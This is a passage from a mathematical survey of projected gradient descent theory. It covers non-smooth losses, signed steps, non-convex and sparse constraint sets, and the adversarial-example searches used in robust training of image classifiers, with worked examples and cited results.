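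So the constrained problem is easier, which surprised Hollender and Zampetakis. A point at the edge of a square can count as stationary without having a small gradient, as the corner does in the needle example. Lower bounds for the whole space therefore do not automatically carry over to a fixed box. For bounded convex sets, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) state less precisely, in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, that PGD needs at most on the order of 1/τ² queries and that no algorithm can avoid a polynomial dependence on 1/τ.

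A step count polynomial in 1/τ is still large at high precision, since each further decimal digit multiplies the theorem's count by 100. Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent*, give strong evidence that no algorithm can reach high precision efficiently in general. PGD can stop when its next step would improve the function by less than τ, or when that step would move by less than τ. They show that finding either kind of stopping point is computationally equivalent to finding an approximately stationary point. When τ may be exponentially small, the problem is, even on the unit square, as hard as any problem in a class that computer scientists believe includes problems with no efficient algorithm. Efficient algorithms do exist for convex functions, even at that precision.

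### Seven to forty steps

Mądry and colleagues' searches take 7 steps per image on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST. The theorem guarantees very little for runs that short, even for a smooth loss and plain gradient steps. For a search that maximises the loss, $f(w_0) - f^*$ is the difference Δ between the highest loss within the budget and the loss at the start. With $K = 1$, the theorem bounds the norm of the gradient mapping at the starting point by $\sqrt{2L\Delta}$. Seven steps lower this bound by a factor of $\sqrt 7$, about 2.6, and forty steps by about 6.3. Lowering it by a factor of 100 takes 10,000 steps per image.

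These are worst-case numbers, and the square example needed only 4 steps, compared with the theorem's bound of 854. A short search may therefore come close to a stationary point on a trained network, but this would depend on the shape of the network's loss, which the theorem does not use and which can only be found by measurement.

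## Non-smooth networks and signed steps

The convergence theorem for plain PGD assumes an $L$-smooth function and steps along the gradient. Adversarial training usually meets neither assumption, because most image networks have kinks and signed PGD keeps only the signs of the gradient. There are theorems for non-smooth functions and for signed steps, but many cover only minimisation, a different algorithm, or a concave loss.

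### What a kink does

The ReLU activation, $\max\{0,u\}$, has slope 0 when $u$ is negative and switches to slope 1 when $u$ is positive. Max-pooling layers output the largest of several neighbouring numbers and switch from one input to another when a different one becomes the largest. At either kind of switch, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels can jump, and then no finite $L$ bounds its rate of change.

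Two ReLU units can compute $|w| = \max\{0,w\} + \max\{0,-w\}$. Plain PGD on this function over the interval from −1 to 1, starting at 0.25 with step size 0.1, moves to 0.15, 0.05 and −0.05, then alternates between the last two. The gradient mapping has size 1 at both points, the same as at the start, so it does not show that the minimum is close.

The usual substitute for the gradient is the Clarke subdifferential. At a given point, it is the set of all weighted averages of the limits of gradients along sequences approaching that point. For $|w|$ at 0, it is the interval $[-1, 1]$. A point $w^*$ is Clarke stationary if some $v$ in the subdifferential at $w^*$ satisfies the usual condition, $\langle v, w - w^*\rangle \ge 0$ for every allowed $w$.

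This is weaker than stationarity for smooth functions. The Clarke subdifferential of $-|w|$ at 0 is also the interval from −1 to 1, so 0 counts as stationary, even though the function decreases at rate 1 in both directions.

### Weak convexity and the Moreau envelope

Some kinks do little harm, including those of weakly convex functions. A function $f$ is $\rho$-weakly convex if $f(w) + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\|w\|_2^2$ is convex. *Stochastic subgradient method converges at the rate $O(k^{-1/4})$* (2018) points out that this class includes every convex function and every $L$-smooth one. It includes $|w|$ but not $-|w|$, because the slope of $-|w|$ drops from 1 to −1 at 0 and adding a parabola can't remove that drop. Weakly convex functions can therefore have V-shaped kinks but not Λ-shaped ones.

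To measure progress on such functions, researchers use a smoothed version called the Moreau envelope. For a number $\lambda > \rho$ it is

$$f_\lambda(w) = \min_{z \in C}\Big\{ f(z) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|z - w\|_2^2 \Big\}.$$

If $\hat w$ is the minimising $z$, the envelope has gradient $\lambda(w - \hat w)$. When this gradient has norm at most $\tau$, the point $\hat w$ lies within $\tau/\lambda$ of $w$ and is stationary to within $\tau$. So a small gradient means that $w$ is close to a nearly stationary point, even if $w$ is not one. For the function $|w|$ with $\lambda = 1$, the envelope near 0 is $w^2/2$. Its gradient at $w = 0.05$ is 0.05, which shows that the minimum is near.

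The projected subgradient method is PGD with any element $v_t$ of the Clarke subdifferential in place of the gradient. Suppose these vectors have norm at most $B$. The minimising point $\hat w_t$ belongs to $C$, so projection cannot increase the distance to it, and

$$f_\lambda(w_{t+1}) \le f_\lambda(w_t) + \lambda\eta\,\langle v_t, \hat w_t - w_t\rangle + \frac{\lambda\eta^2B^2}{2}.$$

Weak convexity makes the inner product at most $-(\lambda-\rho)\|\hat w_t - w_t\|_2^2$. Choosing $\lambda = 2\rho$ then gives

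$$f_\lambda(w_{t+1}) \le f_\lambda(w_t) - \frac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla f_\lambda(w_t)\|_2^2 + \rho\eta^2B^2.$$

Unlike the descent inequality for smooth functions, this one has an error term that does not shrink near a stationary point, so the step size has to be small. Let $\Delta$ be the envelope's initial value minus its minimum. Summing over $K$ steps with the best fixed step size gives a point where $\|\nabla f_\lambda\|_2^2 \le 4B\sqrt{\rho\Delta/K}$. Therefore $16\rho B^2\Delta/\tau^4$ steps are enough, compared with on the order of $1/\tau^2$ for smooth functions. *Stochastic model-based minimization of weakly convex functions* (2018) proves the same $1/\tau^4$ order for a wider family of methods with noisy subgradients.

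### Minimising and maximising are different problems

The inner problem of adversarial training maximises the loss $J$, which is the same as minimising $-J$. The guarantee therefore requires $-J$ to be weakly convex, so $J$ cannot have V-shaped kinks. A single ReLU unit, $J(x) = \max\{0, x\}$, has such a kink, so the theorem covers minimising $J$ but not maximising it.

A real network has positive and negative weights and generally has both kinds of kink, so the theorem may not cover minimisation either. Davis, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues give the example $(1 - \max\{x,0\})^2$ in *Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions* (2018). This is the squared error of one ReLU unit with target 1, and its slope drops from 0 to −2 at $x = 0$.

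Davis and colleagues avoid the problem with a theorem for functions whose graphs divide into finitely many smooth pieces that fit together in a regular way. Networks built from ReLU, logarithms and exponentials have such graphs. Negating a function preserves this property, so the theorem also covers maximisation. They prove that every limit point is Clarke stationary if the iterates stay bounded and the step sizes have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, and they extend the result to constrained problems.

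Their theorem gives no rate, so it implies nothing about a search of 7 or 40 steps, and it excludes the fixed step sizes that such searches normally use. Clarke stationarity is also a weak condition for maximisation. For the loss $|w|$, the point 0 is Clarke stationary even though it minimises the loss.

### Goldstein stationarity

A rate for losses with both kinds of kink requires a looser measure of stationarity. The slope of $|w|$ is 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0, so an algorithm that lands near 0 but not on it never encounters a small gradient. A looser measure can use the Goldstein subdifferential, which contains the Clarke subdifferentials at all points within a radius $R$, together with their weighted averages. For $|w|$ at 0.05 with $R = 0.1$, it contains −1 and 1, and therefore their average, 0.

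Buzaglo and Kornowski (2026), in *Optimal Algorithms for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization with Constraints*, use this idea on convex sets and list adversarial attacks among the applications. Their method reaches tolerance $\tau$ with on the order of $1/(R\tau^3)$ noisy gradients, up to a logarithmic factor, and they prove that no method has a better order. Flipping a function's sign keeps it in the same class, so maximisation is no harder than minimisation.

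Unlike plain PGD, the method takes projected gradient steps in rounds and pulls the point back whenever it moves too far from where the round began. It also evaluates each gradient at a random point on the segment between the start of the round and the current point. The average slope along a segment determines the exact change in the function between its ends, so the proof doesn't need a bound $L$ to relate a gradient at one end to that change.

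The randomness matters because, on boxes and balls, every deterministic algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in the dimension in the worst case, even at a fixed accuracy (Ding and Yuan, 2026, *Deterministic Oracle Complexity for Goldstein Stationarity in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Constraints*). A search that starts at the clean image is deterministic, so this bound applies to it. Mądry and colleagues start their search at a random point, so the theorem does not cover it, but a single random draw does not give it Buzaglo and Kornowski's guarantee.

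Zheng and Lamperski (2025) also use the Goldstein subdifferential in *Quantitative Convergence Analysis of Projected Stochastic Gradient Descent for Non-Convex Losses*, but they use it to relax the constraint rather than the loss, which they assume is smooth. Their measure is the distance from $-\nabla f(w)$ to the outward directions of the allowed set at all points within some radius of $w$. Take $f(w) = w$ on the interval from 1 to 2. The point $w = 1.001$ is just inside the boundary, so the constraint does not offset the gradient of 1, and the measure is 1 if it uses only the outward directions at $w$ itself. A radius of 0.01 includes the endpoint 1, where −1 is an outward direction, so the relaxed measure is 0.

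Zheng and Lamperski study projected gradient descent with noisy gradients on a bounded convex set. They show that the average squared distance after $N$ steps is at most of order $N^{-1/3}$ in expectation. If the noise is independent from step to step and has light tails, a bound of order $N^{-1/5}$ holds with high probability. They acknowledge that the known rate for the Moreau envelope, $N^{-1/2}$, is faster, and do not know whether the difference comes from the measure or from their analysis. Their distance measure has the advantage of reducing to the ordinary gradient norm when there is no constraint.

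This analysis does not cover ReLU losses. It also adds little for the inner problem with a smooth network, because the gradients there are normally exact and the theorem for exact gradients is stronger.

### The sign step as steepest ascent

The fast gradient sign step maximises the linear approximation of the loss over the whole budget. A signed PGD step does the same around the current image, over the smaller cube in which no pixel moves by more than $\alpha$. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, this step raises the linear approximation by $\alpha\|g\|_1$, where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates of $g$. If instead the Euclidean length of the move is at most $\alpha$, the best move is $\alpha g/\|g\|_2$, along the gradient. The sign step is therefore steepest ascent in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, as *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent*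 (2020) also describes it.

The allowed images form a box, and so do the points within $\alpha$ of the current image in every pixel. The intersection of these two boxes is also a box, and the clipped sign step moves to the point in it where the linear approximation is highest. This argument fails for an $\ell_2$ budget because the allowed images no longer form a box.

Signed PGD does very well when every partial derivative keeps its sign throughout the box, because the corner matching those signs is then the global maximum. Suppose the gradient is (3, −0.01) everywhere, the budget is 8 levels and the step is 2 levels. From the clean image, signed PGD reaches the corner (8, −8) in four steps, and every term $\varepsilon|g_i| - g_i\delta_i$ of the Frank-Wolfe gap is zero there. Plain PGD with a step size that moves the first pixel by 2 levels at a time needs 1,200 steps to bring the second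 pixel to −8.

Signed PGD with a fixed step size can fail to converge when the maximum is not at a corner. Consider maximising $-(x - 0.25)^2$ on the interval from −1 to 1, starting at 0 with step 0.1. Signed PGD moves to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, then alternates between 0.2 and 0.3 because the gradient changes sign between them. It never comes closer to the maximum than 0.05. Plain PGD with the same step size shrinks its distance to the maximum by a fifth at each step and converges, but it needs eight steps to come within 0.05, while signed PGD needs two. *On Faster Convergence of Scaled Sign Gradient Descent* (2021) gives similar counterexamples for smooth and strongly convex minimisation.

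### Shrinking the steps

On a smooth loss, smaller and smaller steps cure this, and the proof is short. Let $r_i$ be the distance that pixel $i$ can still move in the direction that raises the loss, which is at most $2\varepsilon$. The Frank-Wolfe gap is then $\sum_i |g_i| r_i$. For $\alpha \le 2\varepsilon$, the clipped step moves the pixel by the smaller of $\alpha$ and $r_i$, and this is at least $\alpha r_i/(2\varepsilon)$. The first-order gain is therefore at least $\alpha/(2\varepsilon)$ times the gap. With $d$ pixel values, curvature can take away at most $Ld\alpha^2/2$, so

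$$J(x^{t+1}) \ge J(x^t) + \frac{\alpha_t}{2\varepsilon}\,\text{gap}_t - \frac{Ld\,\alpha_t^2}{2}.$$

Let $\Delta$ now be the difference between the highest loss in the box and the loss at the start. Summing over $K$ steps gives

$$\min_{t<K}\,\text{gap}_t \le \frac{2\varepsilon\,\big(\Delta + \tfrac{Ld}{2}\sum_t\alpha_t^2\big)}{\sum_t \alpha_t}.$$

With steps proportional to $1/\sqrt{t+1}$, the right-hand side shrinks like $\log K/\sqrt K$. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* proves a rate of the same order for unconstrained problems.

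With a fixed step the bound becomes $2\varepsilon\Delta/(\alpha K) + \varepsilon L d\alpha$, and the second term does not shrink as $K$ grows. In the example above that term equals 0.2, and the actual gaps at 0.2 and 0.3 are 0.08 and 0.13. For Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 settings, with seven steps and 3,072 pixel values, the bound is about $1.14\Delta + 0.76L$, which is too weak to be useful. Even for a linear loss, where $L = 0$, the bound is about $1.14\Delta$, which is larger than the gap of exactly $\Delta$ at the start of the search.

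The Frank-Wolfe method can also use only signs, since on an $\ell_\infty$ ball it moves part of the way towards the corner $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$. Again assuming a smooth loss, *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (2018) proves a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps for a version with momentum, which averages in past gradients. On rounder sets, such as the $\ell_2$ ball, Frank-Wolfe attains the faster rate of $1/T$, but *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) notes that this does not extend to the $\ell_\infty$ ball.

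Kinks undo the cure. Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019), in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*, minimise

$$f(x_1,x_2) = c\,|x_1+x_2| + |x_1-x_2|, \qquad 0 < c < 1.$$

With $c = 0.5$, the gradient at (1.5, 0.5) is (1.5, −0.5), so a signed step lowers the first coordinate and raises the second by the same amount. The second term of $f$ determines the gradient's signs wherever $x_1 + x_2$ is positive and the two coordinates differ. The iterates therefore stay on the line $x_1 + x_2 = 2$, where $f$ is at least 1, so no sequence of step sizes can reach the minimum of 0 at the origin.

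Negating $f$ gives a concave loss that four ReLU units can compute. When signed PGD maximises this loss, it gets stuck in the same way as long as no step reaches the edge of the box. *Broximal Gradient Descent in General Norms* (2026) uses a variant of the example to show that steps over small $\ell_\infty$ balls need not converge on a convex function, even if its slope is bounded.

Karimireddy and colleagues repair the method by storing the difference between the intended step and the signed step taken, then adding it to the next step. They also scale the signs by the average size of the intended step's coordinates. For smooth non-convex functions without constraints, these changes restore the convergence rate of ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

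### Using the raw gradient

If signs can prevent convergence, the obvious remedy is to put the gradient back. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, tried this and found that plain PGD was usually the weaker attack. They blame clipping, which throws away the size of a gradient once a pixel has reached the edge of the budget. Their alternative, raw gradient descent (RGD), keeps an unclipped change $u$ in memory and clips only to compute the gradient:

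$$u^{t+1} = u^t + \alpha\,\nabla_x J\big(\theta,\, x + \mathrm{clip}(u^t),\, y\big).$$

They compared the three searches on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8 levels, tuning the step size of each. Signed PGD started at a random point and the other two at the clean image. Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Search | Robust accuracy after 1 step | After 3 steps | After 7 steps | Pixels at the edge after 7 steps |
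|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed PGD | 65.5% | 46.7% | 43.2% | 86.9% |
| Plain PGD | 58.7% | 46.7% | 44.5% | 59.1% |
| RGD | 55.7% | 45.1% | 42.9% | 70.6% |

Plain PGD started well but improved little after the third step, with many pixels still close to their clean values. Across a wider set of 19 combinations of network and budget, RGD was stronger than signed PGD in 17, by at most 1.2 percentage points, and tied in the other two. Plain PGD was stronger than signed PGD in only four.

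In training, the differences were much larger. With five search steps, networks trained with RGD had a robust accuracy 14 to 17 points higher than those trained with signed PGD, and with ten steps 2 to 9 points higher. A slightly stronger attack seems unlikely to account for gains this large. Weak baselines may explain part of them, since the signed baselines with five steps reached only 26% to 38%, while the published networks that Yang and colleagues attacked at the same budget kept 43% to 57%. The only test was a 10-step signed attack.

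RGD has little theoretical support. For a network with one hidden ReLU layer and squared error, Yang and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much one step can raise the loss, which grows with the size of the step. They infer that larger changes make better attacks, but this does not follow from an upper bound, because a step of the same length in the wrong direction also satisfies it.

### Adaptive scaling

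Dividing each coordinate of the gradient by a typical size of its past values is a compromise between using the raw gradient and using its sign. Signed PGD divides by the current size, so the scaling factor on a coordinate grows without limit as its gradient approaches zero. Tao and colleagues showed in 2025 that replacing the current size with the root mean square of all past gradients, and shrinking the steps like $1/\sqrt t$, turns signed PGD into AdaGrad, a standard optimiser. Their method, AdaMI, applies similar scaling to momentum. Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, instead prevent each coordinate's scaling factor from increasing.

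Both papers prove that the loss at the average of the points visited approaches the maximum at a rate of about $1/\sqrt T$. The proofs allow kinks but assume that the loss is concave on the allowed box. Both papers justify this assumption by arguing that the box is small and that a successful attack raises the loss.

That defence is weak because a convex function stays convex however small the box, and it also rises towards its maximum. A ReLU network is linear in the pixels within each region between kinks, which makes the usual cross-entropy loss convex there, so the loss can be concave within a region only if it is exactly linear. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) is more explicit about this difficulty and states its guarantee only for an idealised smooth and convex model.

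The experiments in the two papers mostly measure transfer, the share of images changed to fool one network that also fool another. With a budget of 8 levels and changes computed on a ResNet-34, AdaGrad fooled a DenseNet-121 on 28.4% of images, and signed PGD fooled it on 20.6%. With momentum, AdaMI reached 51.5% and the signed version 47.2%. All four methods fooled the ResNet-34 itself on at least 98.7% of images, so those results are too close to the maximum to show much about which method searches better. The 2025 paper also tracked the loss, which measures the search more directly, and AdaMI raised it faster than the signed momentum method.

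The 2026 paper treats falling transfer as evidence that signed steps are unstable. As the number of steps rose from 2 to 20, the basic iterative method's success rate against a second network fell from 37.1% to 15.5%. But the step size was the budget divided by the number of steps, so the longer searches also took smaller steps. A search can also raise the loss on the network it was run on while its changes to the image become too specific to fool another. In the paper's 10-step comparison, the method fooled the network it was run on for 99.7% of images and the second network for 18.5%.

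The experiments with the new method also use a different step size from the one in its theorem. The proof multiplies the scaling factors by a step size that shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$, but the experiments keep it fixed. The factors may then stop shrinking, and the theorem no longer applies, even when the loss is concave.

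## When the constraint set is itself non-convex

On a non-convex set, PGD with a small enough step size still lowers the objective function at every step, and its limit points are still stationary. But stationarity is harder to interpret, because conditions for it that are equivalent on convex sets are no longer equivalent. The step size also matters more, since a short step can leave PGD stuck at a point that a longer one would escape.

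A useful small example is the set of points in the plane with at most one non-zero coordinate,

$$C = \{(w_1, w_2) : w_1 = 0 \text{ or } w_2 = 0\},$$

which is a cross made of the two axes. To project a point onto the cross, keep the coordinate with the larger absolute value and set the other to zero.

### What projection loses

Projection onto a convex set never moves two points further apart, but projection onto a non-convex set can. On the cross formed by the two coordinate axes, (1, 0.9) projects to (1, 0) and (0.9, 1) projects to (0, 1), so two points 0.14 apart end up 1.41 apart. A point can also have more than one nearest point in the set, as (1, 1) does on the cross. *On Asymptotic Linear Convergence of Projected Gradient Descent for Constrained Least Squares* (Vu and Raich, 2021) gives a more extreme case, in which every point of a sphere is equally close to its centre. When there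 are several nearest points, PGD has to pick one.

The angle property fails too. From (1, 0), the direction back to (1, 0.9) and the direction to the allowed point (0, 1) make an acute angle, so the convex proof's first inequality no longer follows. A weaker one does. The current point $w_t$ is itself allowed, so the projected point cannot be further than $w_t$ from the end of the gradient step. Squaring the two distances gives

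$$\langle \nabla f(w_t), G_t\rangle \ge \tfrac12\|G_t\|_2^2,$$

with ½ where the convex case has 1. If $f$ is $L$-smooth on the whole space, each step therefore lowers it by at least $\tfrac{\eta}{2}(1 - L\eta)\|G_t\|_2^2$. This is positive only for step sizes below $1/L$, half the convex limit. Summing over $K$ steps still shows that the smallest gradient mapping shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$, but a small gradient mapping no longer guarantees that a stationary point is near.

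### Three notions of stationarity

A tangent direction at $w$ is a limit of directions from $w$ to allowed points that approach it. A regular normal at $w$ is a vector $v$ with $\langle v, u\rangle \le 0$ for every tangent direction $u$. These two ideas are enough to state three conditions on a point $w^*$, from weakest to strongest:

- Mordukhovich stationary: there are allowed points $w_k \to w^*$ and regular normals $v_k$ at those points with $v_k \to -\nabla f(w^*)$.
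- Bouligand stationary: $-\nabla f(w^*)$ is a regular normal at $w^*$ itself, so $\langle \nabla f(w^*), u\rangle \ge 0$ for every tangent direction $u$.
- Proximally stationary: $w^* \in P_C(w^* - \eta\nabla f(w^*))$ for some $\eta > 0$, where $P_C$ now stands for the set of all nearest points.

Bouligand stationarity is the usual condition that no allowed direction improves the function to first order. Proximal stationarity means that PGD can stay at the point for at least one step size. On a convex set, all three conditions are equivalent.

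The weakest condition can hold at a point where the function still decreases along a feasible direction. Let $f(w) = \tfrac12\|w - (1,0)\|_2^2$ on the cross. At the origin, $-\nabla f = (1, 0)$ and the function falls at rate 1 along the first axis, so the origin is not Bouligand stationary. But at every point $(0, t)$ with $t \neq 0$, the only tangent directions are vertical, so $(1, 0)$ is a regular normal. Letting $t$ go to zero shows that $(1, 0)$ is a limiting normal at the origin, which makes the origin Mordukhovich stationary. PGD started at the origin still moves to $(\eta, 0)$ on its first step and continues to the minimum at $(1, 0)$.

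*A note on stationarity in constrained optimization* (Pauwels, 2024) shows that such points depend on an unlucky alignment of function and set. If polynomial equations and inequalities describe both, adding almost any linear term to $f$ makes every Mordukhovich stationary point Bouligand stationary. In the example, moving the target from (1, 0) to (1, 0.01) is enough.

### What PGD converges to

Until recently, the general theorems for PGD with a line search, such as Bertsekas's step-size rule, guaranteed only Mordukhovich stationarity. *Projected Gradient Descent Accumulates at Bouligand Stationary Points* (Olikier and Waldspurger, 2024) proves a stronger result. Every limit point of PGD with a line search is Bouligand stationary if the constraint set is non-empty and closed and the gradient is continuous. If the gradient is also locally Lipschitz, meaning that a finite $L$ exists on each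 bounded region, every limit point is proximally stationary. Both results hold for any choice of nearest point in the projection step.

The proof assumes, for contradiction, that a subsequence of the PGD iterates converges to a point $\bar w$ that is not Bouligand stationary. Near such a point, the line search accepts only step sizes above some fixed positive number. The decrease test then forces the iterates that follow those in the subsequence to converge to $\bar w$ as well. In the limit, $\bar w$ is a nearest point in the constraint set to $\bar w - \eta\nabla f(\bar w)$ for some positive $\eta$. It is therefore proximally stationary, and hence Bouligand stationary, which contradicts the assumption.

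No stronger first-order guarantee is possible under these assumptions, because any stricter condition would exclude some global minima. Suppose proximal stationarity allows $-\nabla f(w) = v$, which means that $w$ is a nearest allowed point to $w + \eta v$. Then $w$ minimises the smooth function $\tfrac{1}{2\eta}\|z - (w + \eta v)\|_2^2$ over allowed $z$, and the negative gradient of this function at $w$ is exactly $v$, so a condition that excluded $v$ would exclude a global minimum. A similar result holds for Bouligand stationarity when the gradient is only continuous.

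The local Lipschitz assumption is necessary for the stronger conclusion. Olikier and Waldspurger give as a counterexample the function $\tfrac12(w_1-1)^2 + |w_2|^{3/2}$ on the region where $w_2 \ge \max\{0, w_1^{3/5}\}$. The origin is its only minimum, but the boundary rises so steeply there that a PGD step of any size from the origin lands where the function is higher.

The theorem gives no rate, and a small gradient mapping can be misleading here, as it can near a saddle. With the target again at (1, 0), PGD started from (0, 1) with a step size of 0.01 moves slowly down the vertical axis. At height $t$ the gradient mapping has size $t$, so a tolerance of 0.02 stops PGD after 390 steps. Without that stop, it would have switched to the horizontal axis about 70 steps later and moved toward the minimum.

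A variant called projected-projected gradient descent stays on the vertical axis. Before each step, it projects the negative gradient onto the tangent directions, which removes the horizontal part on that axis. With a step size of 0.45, its heights are 1, 0.55, 0.30 and so on, and it converges to the origin. PGD with the same step size reaches (0.45, 0) at its second step and then converges to (1, 0).

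### A local minimum that depends on the step size

PGD can stop at a poor solution even when that point is proximally stationary. If the target moves to (1, 1.2), then $f(w) = \tfrac12\|w - (1, 1.2)\|_2^2$ and $L = 1$. The minimum over the cross is at (0, 1.2), with value 0.5. The point (1, 0) has value 0.72 and is a local minimum, because every nearby allowed point is on the horizontal axis.

A gradient step from (1, 0) leads to $(1, 1.2\eta)$. With $\eta = 0.5$, this is (1, 0.6), which projects back to (1, 0), so PGD never leaves that point. With $\eta = 0.9$, it is (1, 1.08), which projects to (0, 1.08), and PGD continues to the global minimum. Both step sizes are below $1/L$, and the outcome changes at $\eta = 1/1.2$, about 0.83.

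So a convergence theorem for a non-convex set should take the step size into account. For a fixed step size below $1/L$, Pauwels proves that every limit point $\bar w$ satisfies

$$f(w) \ge f(\bar w) - \frac{1}{\eta}\|w - \bar w\|_2^2 \quad \text{for all } w \in C.$$

Unlike the three stationarity conditions, this inequality compares $\bar w$ with allowed points far away, and it becomes stricter as $\eta$ grows. It matters most for sets of isolated points, such as vectors whose entries are all +1 or −1. Every point in such a set is proximally stationary, because a short enough step always projects back to it, so Olikier and Waldspurger's theorem rules out none of them. Longer steps are not always available, however, because a function that curves strongly in even one direction has a large $L$, which keeps the permitted step size small in all directions.

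### Local concavity coefficients

Rates close to those for convex sets return if PGD starts near the solution and the set bends only mildly there. Barber and Ha (2017), in *Gradient descent with nonconvex constraints*, measure the bending by how badly the angle property fails. In its Euclidean form, their local concavity coefficient $\gamma_w$ is the smallest number for which

$$\langle y - w,\, z - w\rangle \le \gamma_w\,\|z - w\|_2\,\|y - w\|_2^2$$

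for every allowed $y$ and every $z$ that projects to $w$. Convex sets have $\gamma_w = 0$ everywhere. Barber and Ha set the coefficient to infinity where projection is discontinuous arbitrarily close to $w$.

For the cross at $(t, 0)$ with $t > 0$, the worst case is a vertical displacement $z - w = (0, s)$ and an allowed point $y = (0, r)$. The inequality becomes $rs \le \gamma_w |s|(t^2 + r^2)$, which is tightest at $r = t$ and gives $\gamma_w = 1/(2t)$. By this measure, the set is therefore nearly convex at points far out on an axis, but the coefficient grows without bound as the point approaches the origin.

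Suppose $f$ is $L$-smooth and $\mu$-strongly convex, meaning that $f(w) - \tfrac{\mu}{2}\|w\|_2^2$ is convex. Barber and Ha's theorem requires

$$2\gamma_w\|\nabla f(w')\|_2 \le (1 - c)\,\mu$$

for some $c > 0$ and all allowed $w, w'$ in a ball around the minimum $\hat w$. If PGD starts in that ball with step size $1/L$, then

$$\|w_t - \hat w\|_2^2 \le \Big(1 - \frac{2c\mu}{\mu + L}\Big)^t \|w_0 - \hat w\|_2^2.$$

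Setting $c = 1$ gives the known rate for a convex set. (The full theorem also allows other norms and small violations of strong convexity.)

For the target (1, 1.2), $\mu = 1$, and the gradient has length 1 at the global minimum (0, 1.2). The left side of the condition there is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2.4} \times 1$, or about 0.83, so the condition holds near that point. At the local minimum (1, 0), the left side is 1.2, so the condition fails.

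Barber and Ha also prove that the condition is close to necessary. At any point with a finite positive coefficient, some strongly convex function violates it by an arbitrarily small amount and traps PGD with small steps, although the point is not the minimum. The trap need not even be a local minimum. Replace the cross by the 2 × 2 matrices of rank at most 1, and the target by the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 1.2. PGD stays at the matrix with entries 1 and 0 on its diagonal for any step size below 0.83, as it did on the cross. But now the allowed matrices

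$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & t \\ t & t^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

lead away from it with a lower value for every $t$ between 0 and about 0.63.

### Momentum and other directions

Olikier and Waldspurger asked whether their theorem extends to directions other than the negative gradient. Lapucci and Scuppa (2026), in *Fully Convergent Projection-based Methods with Momentum under Nonconvex Geometric Constraints*, show that a direct extension fails on the cross, because projection can turn a downhill step uphill, as Chen warned for convex sets. They take $f(w) = \tfrac12 w_1^2 + w_2^2 - 3w_2$ at the point $(1, 0)$, where the gradient is $(1, -3)$ and $(1, 3)$ is a downhill direction. A step of size $t$ leads to $(1+t, 3t)$, which projects to $(1+t, 0)$ whenever $0 < t < \tfrac12$. For every such $t$, $f$ is higher there than at $(1, 0)$, so the line search can keep shortening the step forever, even though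 $(1, 0)$ is not stationary in any of the three senses.

This is a problem for momentum, which adds a multiple of the previous move to the gradient step. Lapucci and Scuppa's remedy is to reduce the momentum as the line search shortens the step:

$$w_{t+1} \in P_C\big(w_t - \eta\nabla f(w_t) + \beta(\eta)(w_t - w_{t-1})\big).$$

If $\beta(\eta)$ is zero for all step sizes below some positive threshold, the method becomes plain PGD at those step sizes, and they recover both of Olikier and Waldspurger's conclusions. If momentum only fades gradually, they prove Mordukhovich stationarity. In their tests on problems with sparsity and rank constraints, momentum made the method computationally effective.

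Signed steps also change the direction of the update, and on sparse sets they discard the relative sizes of the gradient's entries, which projection uses to select coordinates. Suppose the target is (1, 0.1) and the search starts at the origin. Plain PGD moves to $(\eta, 0.1\eta)$ and projects onto the first axis, which contains the minimum. A signed step moves to $(\alpha, \alpha)$, which is equally close to both axes. If the tie goes to the second axis and $\alpha = 0.05$, signed PGD ends at (0, 0.1), where the function is 0.5, a hundred times its constrained minimum of 0.005.

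### Perturbations limited to a few pixels

In robust learning, sparse sets describe attacks that can change only a few pixels, but by a large amount. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) compares such changes to failed pixels, a sticker on an object or dirt on a windscreen. The perturbation budget is now the maximum number $k$ of pixels that can change, and a colour pixel counts once however many of its three channels change. The allowed images form a union of boxes, one for each choice of $k$ pixels. A 32 × 32 image with $k = 10$ has more than $10^{23}$ such choices.

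Despite that number, exact projection is easy. Croce and Hein first clip each pixel to its permitted range. Let $x_i$ be the original pixel, $y_i$ the proposed one and $z_i$ the clipped one. The gain from letting pixel $i$ change is

$$\|y_i - x_i\|_2^2 - \|y_i - z_i\|_2^2,$$

and the projection changes the $k$ pixels with the largest gains and restores the rest. Suppose $k = 1$ and two grey pixels at 0.9 and 0.5 have proposed values 1.5 and 0.9. The first pixel has the larger proposed change, but clipping it to 1 leaves a gain of only 0.11, compared with 0.16 for the second. The projection therefore changes the second pixel.

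The same method handles an additional limit on how much each pixel may change. Croce and Hein use this limit to confine changes to areas of high local contrast, where people are less likely to notice them. These attacks succeeded on 50% to 70% of images against standard networks.

The exact projection meets one requirement of Olikier and Waldspurger's theorem, and limit points exist because the set is closed and bounded. The other requirements are harder to meet. The gradient of a ReLU network is not continuous. The attack that Croce and Hein adapt from Mądry and colleagues uses a preset step size and number of steps, but the theorem requires a line search and concerns behavior in the limit. Barber and Ha's rate is even harder to apply to an attack because it would need the loss to be strongly concave near its maximum, and the cross-entropy loss of a ReLU network is convex between kinks.

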